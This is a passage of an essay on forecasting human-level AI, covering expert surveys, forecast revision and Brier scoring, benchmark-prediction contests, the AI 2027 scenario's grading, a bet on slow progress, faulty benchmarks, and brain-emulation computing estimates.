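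Whether every expired prediction has failed depends on how AGI is defined. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed. The survey defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. In these respondents' view, anyone who predicted such a system by 2026 was right. A further 24% expected AGI within two years, and 19% within three to five. The survey had only 103 respondents, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that people may still disagree long after a prediction's date about whether it failed.

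### Four surveys of AI researchers

Revisions to forecasters' dates can also be informative before the outcome is known. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of each milestone. The HLMI question covers every task, and the question on full automation of labour covers every occupation.

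| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | Full automation of labour | Gap between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The respondent counts are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The prediction-market question *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* gives the full-automation date from the 2016 survey. The other dates are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.

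AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, so their forecasts were already nearly two years old. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The survey can't show whether most researchers have changed their minds since 2024. According to Portfolio, it also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its sample. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied, down from 15% the year before.

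In 2023, researchers forecast a wait of 24 years for HLMI, and in 2024 they forecast 18. Both waits are within the range that Armstrong and Sotala thought people favoured out of habit. But a fixed habit of saying "about twenty years" doesn't explain these forecasts, because researchers with that habit would have given the same answer in 2016 and 2022, when the forecast waits were 45 and 38 years. The wait shortened by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. The passage of time accounts for eight of those years, and researchers choosing earlier dates accounts for the other 19.

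The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, its largest change. In those fourteen months OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so researchers had good reason to reconsider. AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so different respondents may account for part of the change. The date moved another five years earlier in 2024, and this change is easier to interpret because AI Impacts recruited from the same six venues.

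The dates for full automation moved less steadily. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for HLMI hardly changed, and then 48 years earlier by 2023. It is hard to think of anything researchers learned before 2022 that would delay the automation of every occupation by that much without affecting the automation of every task.

Part of the movement may come from how the combined forecast is calculated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting curves to the answers and combining them both require judgement. These choices matter most for distant dates. In 2023, the combined forecast reached 50% only after 93 years, so the date depends heavily on how the chosen curve continues past 50 years, usually the longest period the survey specified. Fewer people also answered this question than the HLMI question in 2023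 (774 compared with 1,714).

The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 104 years to 56, but it is still far too wide for questions that mean almost the same thing. Researchers cannot be right about both 2042 and 2098, so we already know that at least one of the dates is badly wrong. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey still do not know why the answers differ so much.

### When a revision signals a mistake

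Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to news, but they should not be able to tell in advance which way the news will move their forecast on average. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and is sure they will say 40% next year. They already have whatever reason will lead them to 40%, so they should say 40% now.

More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, each weighted by how likely it is:

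$$P_{\text{now}} = w_1P_1 + w_2P_2 + \dots$$

The rule concerns the average change, and a forecaster may still know which direction is more likely. Suppose that the forecaster who says 30% sees a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise the figure to 75%. Without a breakthrough, they would lower it to 25%. The average is

$$0.1 \times 75\% + 0.9 \times 25\% = 30\%.$$

This forecaster expects to become slightly more pessimistic in nine years out of ten and much more optimistic in the tenth, so a few small moves in the same direction don't indicate a mistake. If the small moves continue and a large opposite move never comes, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

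Forecasts also change as time passes without human-level AI. A forecaster who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median date twenty years ahead. If a year passes without it, the yearly chance stays the same, so the median is still twenty years ahead and the forecast date moves a year later. The forecast is still sound, because the small chance of immediate arrival balances the likely delay. As long as human-level AI has not arrived, some movement toward later dates is normal, and forecasters need encouraging news to keep their dates unchanged.

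In October 2025, the median forecast on the easier of Metaculus's two AGI questions was that a weakly general system would arrive in October 2027. By June 2026, the median had moved eight months later, to June 2028, so the system was still predicted to be two years away. AI improved a great deal in those months, but the question resolves only when a single system passes several specific tests. Forecasters may have been waiting for somebody to set up those tests as much as for better AI.

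Over a longer period, this question's median has moved later by more than the passing of time can easily explain. It was once January 2026, so forecasters who trusted it were too optimistic about that particular list of conditions. The median for the harder Metaculus question, about general AI, moved nine months earlier in five months, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. Correcting Metaculus for a general tendency to be too early or too late would therefore require opposite adjustments for the two questions.

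The AI Impacts dates for HLMI are the best candidate for slow reactions, because all three revisions made them earlier when the lack of human-level AI should have made them slightly later. If we assume that the average shift of about 2.4 years per year will continue, the survey date and the calendar will meet around 2030:

$$\frac{18}{1+2.4} \approx 5.3 \text{ years after the end of 2024.}$$

Someone who is confident that researchers will keep choosing earlier dates at this rate should therefore expect HLMI around 2030 rather than in 2042. Three revisions are weak evidence for that confidence. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, and most of the change came from a single period with unusually big news. Other forecasts that became earlier in the same period are not independent confirmation, because the forecasters were reacting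 to the same AI systems.

Comparing dates from different surveys is even less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered in the spring of 2026, over a year after the latest AI Impacts respondents, and their median date for AGI was 2050, compared with 2042 in the AI Impacts survey. Different people were answering different questions, and the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the later date doesn't necessarily reflect growing caution. Superforecasters who answered the same question as the institute's experts gave 2047, so the choice of group alone made a difference of three years.

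One question from the institute's panel shows revisions more clearly because the same people answered it twice, nine months apart. They estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small increases can hide a good deal of disagreement about what the nine months showed. About 15% of respondents raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, while the rest changed it by one level or less.

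## Scoring forecasts before human-level AI arrives

A forecaster can revise sensibly for years and still be badly wrong, and nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI in 2042 until then. But people can check shorter-term predictions based on the same view, such as an AI's result on a test by the end of next year. To do this, they need a rule for deciding whether each prediction came true, a way to score probabilities, and a simple forecast for comparison.

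### Rules, scores and baselines

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is not what matters. Someone who thinks the number of lines does matter could have judged it differently, and Amodei's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

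*AI forecasting two years in* describes a forecast that avoided this problem. In July 2022 its author published probabilities for AI's best scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The best score on each test was the highest that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine learning system by 30 June 2023. The author also published the reasoning in advance, so readers could check whether a good forecast had come from good reasons.

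*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that questions in forecasting tournaments have to be specific, have a deadline and allow a clear verdict, and that few real decisions meet these conditions. Whether AI is becoming a good research colleague may matter more for the date of human-level AI than any test score, but it makes a poor tournament question.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Each probability $p$ is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference over $N$ questions:

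$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A survey by the website AI Digest provides a real example. Around the start of 2025, it asked people whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its own models by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the score is

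$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.16+0.49+0.12}{3} \approx 0.26.$$

This is slightly worse than answering 50% three times, although two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The 30% forecast accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, because squaring penalises large errors heavily. A fourth question, about persuasion, went unresolved because OpenAI dropped that category during the year, which shows that fixed rules can fail if somebody else controls what they refer to.

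The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two qualities that produce a low score. Forecasters should be calibrated, so that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and they should give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If 30% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not show which events are more likely.

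A score means little without a comparison, since some sets of questions are easier than others. One simple baseline assumes that nothing will change, and another extends the recent trend. Forecasters who cannot beat these have added nothing to simple extrapolation.

### The AI Digest survey

The same survey asked what values five AI benchmarks and two broader measures would reach by the end of 2025. It had 421 participants, though not everyone answered every question. The table compares the median forecast with the outcome and with a forecast of no change. The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3, which sharply raised two of them while the survey was open.

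| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
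| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7B | \$16B | \$30.4B | \$14.4B | \$25.7B |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution, and on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. People who answered before o3 came out were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the overall median combines errors in opposite directions.

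The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on Cybench. Many had not extrapolated the benchmark's trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that companies were competing on this benchmark in particular, which was true, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing.

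The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a figure of \$4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. With year-end figures, the total would have been about \$6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most \$19.2 billion from the corrected figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. A simple trend would have been about as inaccurate as the respondents were. On public concern, however, a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than theirs.

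Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid range for each question. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained the outcome. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86–87% did, so people were slightly too cautious. The share was 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. Each figure is weak evidence of calibration because a single surprise makes many people wrong at once, but respondents were clearly too sure about revenue.

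### People with different dates did about equally well

Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. They scored no better than the rest on the benchmark questions, though one might expect them to if fast progress in 2025 were a sign that they were right. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

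The groups that expected HLMI earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But a person can expect HLMI late for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Epoch AI compares Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what a high score would mean, so Erdil can predict the same scores as Lifland and still think most of the work remains to be done.

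The sample also limits the comparison. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Most of the "later" group therefore expected it in the 2030s. The survey compared people who disagreed by perhaps five or ten years, and it provides very little evidence about people who expect HLMI in 2100.

### A tournament and a set of milestones

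The Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in 2025, scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had outcomes by the middle of that year.

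Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
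| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on all four, but these results are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised every score in the table. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost \$4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50.

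Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either baseline. Assuming no change worked well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, but it would have forecast the benchmarks very badly. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten "no change", but it did not beat the trend. Metaculus, however, reports that its own crowd's combined forecasts on AI questions clearly outperformed naive baselines.

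At least one forecast from this period was too high. In a separate question, Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), 36 forecasters predicted the best result on difficult QuALITY questions by January 2025. Their median was 80.6, but the question resolved at 69.7. The tournament's participants, however, had underestimated progress on a test with the same name. The two questions may have used different deadlines, subsets or lists of results, so whether AI did better than forecasters expected on QuALITY depends on the rules.

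The 2016 AI Impacts survey gives the longest record. Respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive and when AI would be able to do 32 narrower things, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing good Python code. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, took the median answers and checked which milestones AI had met by February 2023. He judged that it had met ten, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine.

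Levermore gives a Brier score of 0.19 in one version of his analysis and 0.21 in another. Recalculating from his list of milestones gives 0.21. The difference hardly matters, since reversing his verdict on one milestone could move the score by 0.025, and he calls these verdicts somewhat subjective. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he explains that he also did not count GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, although he thought its abilities were probably complete by February.

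Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well, but their score of 0.21 was only slightly better than a simple baseline. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met but didn't know which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts were right about the overall amount of progress, but AI advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

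Levermore also tested whether the same forecasts would have scored better if every date had been 1.5 times as far away or 1.5 times nearer. In the version that scored 0.21, the scores worsen to 0.27 and 0.29, respectively. Part of this comes from rounding, because he rounded the probability to one that the respondents had named, with a minimum of 10%, instead of fitting a curve to each set of answers. Applying that rule to his list gives about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The original dates still score best, but a couple of changed verdicts could remove the difference.

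Researchers' forecasts may be accurate in one survey but not in the next. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that ChatGPT met some milestones a few months after researchers in the 2022 survey had put them about five years away.

### Grading AI 2027

A scenario can also provide dated claims. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might take over coding at a leading company and develop into superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the forecasters estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

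OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about \$20 billion a year instead of \$18 billion. Its valuation reached \$500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. AI's speedup of research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had come to think they overestimated it at the start.

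The overall figure depends on how the forecasters combined the results. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the category scores, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters prefer the lower figures because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This is reasonable, but they made the choice after they knew the outcomes.

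The scenario's rapid change runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that change would start about 32 months after publication (21/0.65). The table repeats the calculation for the other figures.

| Way of combining the predictions | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
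| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Their grade for time horizons has a different difficulty, which is that it depends on the forecast used for comparison. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their original model that matched the scenario. But the graph they had published contained an error and showed faster growth, and the actual pace was only 0.66 times the pace on that graph. The 1.04 figure is the better test of their model. Readers who relied on the graph in 2025 would have expected faster growth than occurred, so the 0.66 figure is the test of what they told the public.

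Much of *AI 2027* is description, and the forecasters judged most of that to be on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that computer-using assistants would attract little use while coding agents changed programmers' work. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the forecasters later estimated the lead at two months at most. These verdicts are harder to check because the forecasters also decided what would count as a match.

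The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then much earlier in 2026, so the 65% was not a lasting sign of slow progress. The scenario's predictions for 2026 have also had mixed results so far. It predicted that the leading company would earn \$55 billion a year, and Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears \$70B* (September 2026), citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had passed that. It also predicted a valuation of \$2.5 trillion for that company, but Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI was seeking investment at about \$1.4 trillion. In a typical run of the original model, the 80% time horizon reached about three working weeks by the end of 2026. That is nearly five doublings beyond the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in the spring, though METR can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

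### A bet on slow progress

People who bet have a reason to state their terms carefully, because money depends on them. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a forum post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They named seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
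- a training run that used more than $10^{30}$ FLOP or \$1 billion worth of hardware
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in the programming benchmark APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away about as fast as a person
- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

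They bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by 2026, and at three to one in their favour that no more than one would happen by 2030. One person took the first bet for \$500. Another took the second, risking \$1,500 to win \$500.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, both long before the deadlines. Barnett had begun to doubt the bet within months, after a language model did unexpectedly well on MATH. He then looked through the problems for the first time and found that many needed only routine calculation. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test seem hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. By his account, the result was surprising mostly because MATH was easier than it had seemed, and only partly because AI was good at mathematics.

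He later reviewed the other milestones and thought he should have seen the problem with nearly all of them. Random guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU. The computing used in large training runs had been doubling every six months, and that trend had to continue for only another three and a half years to reach the \$1 billion milestone. The dishwashing robot was the one prediction he still considered basically right. So Barnett and Besiroglu, who wanted to show that progress would be slow, had not compared their milestones with existing trends, though extending those trends on a graph would have revealed the problem.

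Their concession is weaker evidence for early human-level AI than it might seem. Other forum members pointed out that the terms did not contradict the post. A person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept even odds unless they think two of the milestones are more likely than not, which is a separate claim. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but at three to one he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so the side he took does not show which outcome he expected.

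The winner of a bet on human-level AI may also be unable to enjoy the money. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, gains little by collecting \$500 afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him at the start. Yudkowsky must repay him with a profit if the world still exists in 2030. Long bets also tie up money. The person who risked \$1,500 stood to gain \$500 over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. Few people accepted the offer, perhaps more because of these terms than because they lacked confidence in fast progress.

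After conceding, Barnett separated two dates that people often confuse. His median forecast for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He revised both because of the same evidence, and they were still 22 years apart.

### Faulty tests

All of these scores are valid only if the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Barnett learned from a DeepMind paper that programs could pass every check in APPS without being correct. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the period the AI Digest respondents were forecasting, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The 72.6% score on OSWorld is therefore not strictly comparable with the 24.5% from which the forecasters started.

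SWE-bench Verified has caused the most confusion. Both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents overestimated it, and Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty questions were responsible, since other analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of them and one model or another had solved 87% of the set. OpenAI then examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems. A model that could solve everything else would score

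$$\frac{500-82}{500} \approx 84\%.$$

The actual score of 80.9% is close to that ceiling, and the median forecast of 88% is above it. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which could explain how they passed a few of the faulty checks and together reached 87%. The forecasters may have correctly predicted how well AI would program but misjudged the test.

A faulty test can also make a forecast look better than it was. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may not have changed any scores, but the people who predicted 40% were forecasting the result of the faulty version, so coming within one point now seems less remarkable.

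### From accurate forecasts to a final date

The tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the distant future. If they did, one could give their long-term views more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risk they assigned to AI or other dangers by 2100. Levermore warns that skill at forecasting narrow milestones may not extend to forecasting human-level AI.

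A milestone helps to decide between two views only if they imply different probabilities for it. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a certain test score, while another expects it in 2060 and gives a 50% chance. If AI reaches the score, the odds in favour of the first view rise by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2. If both had said 60%, the odds would not change, however accurate that forecast was. The AI Digest questions tested how well people could predict benchmarks, but the two groups' forecasts seem to have overlapped too much for the results to show which group was right about HLMI.

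We will learn little from some questions, even though people disagree on them, if the likelier outcome occurs. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the odds shift toward the specialists by a factor of nine, but if he does not, they shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09.

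Revenue may be a better measure, because people who expect human-level AI at quite different dates treat it as evidence. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate that people with early dates predict, but more useful at the rate that people with late dates predict. Revenue growth of 4.8 times in one year does not fit the claim about usefulness. In a prediction that Taylor collected, Erdil gives about a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years. He says that extending the growth in revenue leads to this outcome, but he gives it only 30% because he doubts that the growth will last.

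Revenue cannot keep growing at its 2025 rate. If it grew 4.8-fold every year from \$30.4 billion, it would exceed today's world economy, roughly \$100 trillion, in a little over five years. Either growth slows well before then or AI takes over a large part of the world's paid work. Erdil and the forecasters with earlier dates expect the slowdown at very different levels of revenue, so they can learn something from each year's figures that they would not learn from another benchmark score.

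## How soon brain emulation could arrive

Benchmark scores and revenue are of little use for forecasting brain emulation, but in one respect it is easier to forecast than AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) observe that the goal of emulation seems well defined, whereas nobody has a clear measure of how far AI is from success.

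### From a brain to a running model

Current methods of mapping a brain's wiring destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

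A connectome shows little about how strongly a synapse affects the next cell or how easily a neuron fires, because these properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes barely detect. Researchers have to infer these properties, for example by recording neurons in living animals or by activating one neuron with light and seeing which others respond. They then write equations for the cells and synapses, fit the equations to the measurements, and run the model with a simulated or robotic body.

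Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete list of the brain's parts and correct rules for how they interact would be enough for its behaviour to emerge. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation only if the same internal causes produce them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

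### Computing needs in the 2008 roadmap

How much computing a brain emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it must reproduce. A program that emulates an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents behind them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have some level below which the details don't affect behaviour. If there is no such level, as in a turbulent fluid, emulation may be infeasible.

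For each level of detail at which a brain might be emulated, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates the operations per second needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which \$1 million would buy that much computing power. One set of dates extends the price trend for ordinary computers, where a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 6.4 years. The other extends the trend for supercomputers, where the same tenfold gain takes less than four years.

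| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within cells | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
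| Metabolites | Also concentrations of small molecules | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | Also the position of each molecule | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 |

The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that brain emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and metabolites. A project with \$1 billion could reach any level about 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one.

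The slower trend has held up much better. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs \$30,000, \$1 million buys 33 of them, which together perform about $2\times10^{15}$ ordinary operations per second. The trend for ordinary computers gives $3\times10^{15}$ for 2026, while the supercomputer trend gives over ten thousand times more. (These chips are much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs, but brain models benefit less from that.)

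The computing requirement has also become a little clearer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a website by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives about $10^{19}$ FLOP per second and one to three petabytes of memory for a human brain. The roadmap's figure for a spiking network is a tenth of that speed, but Sandberg and Bostrom's table seems to contain an error, because the inputs they list for that level ($10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 times a second) also multiply to $10^{19}$. At the H100's price, \$1 billion buys a fifth of that speed today. On the slower trend it would buy all of it by about 2031, although Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and the links between chips to be harder to provide than speed.

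In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely constraints on brain emulation were computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. If simple models of neurons are good enough, sufficient computing power will probably be available long before there is a model of a human brain to run on it.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, here 100,000. Each run has five steps:

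1. Draw the level of detail that emulation requires, from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology with a spread of about one level. This sets the computing requirement.
2. Draw a budget for computing between \$1 million and \$1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computer prices by fitting an S-curve to a random sample of historical data, so that improvement eventually levels off. Hardware is ready when the budget buys the required computing.
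4. Draw the year in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at any time in the next 30 years with equal probability. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model starts in the same year, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. Take the latest of the three dates:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

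Suppose that in one run scanning is ready in 2042, neuroscience in 2055 and hardware in 2058. Emulation arrives in 2058, when the last of the three is ready. If scanning were ready ten years earlier, that date would not change. If hardware were ready eight years earlier, emulation would arrive only three years earlier, in 2055, because neuroscience would then be last.

Emulation needs all three components, so its estimated date is later than the date for any one of them. If each component independently had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be one in eight. For emulation to have an even chance of arriving by 2050, each component would need a 79% chance of being ready.

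Sandberg's median date for brain emulation is 2064, counting only the runs in which it arrives. In 20% of runs, computers never become good enough. He also tried an older set of computer prices, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing improves exponentially without levelling off.

| Computing trend | Runs without emulation | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
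| S-curve, main data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Exponential | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

If we include the runs without emulation, the main version reaches a 50% chance of emulation around 2072, by the same calculation as for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The Nordhaus version never reaches 50%. Its long-run assumptions about computing are more pessimistic, yet its median, which leaves out the runs without emulation, is five years earlier. One likely reason is that many of the runs that would have produced late dates never reach emulation. The median alone therefore makes the more pessimistic version look like the more optimistic one.

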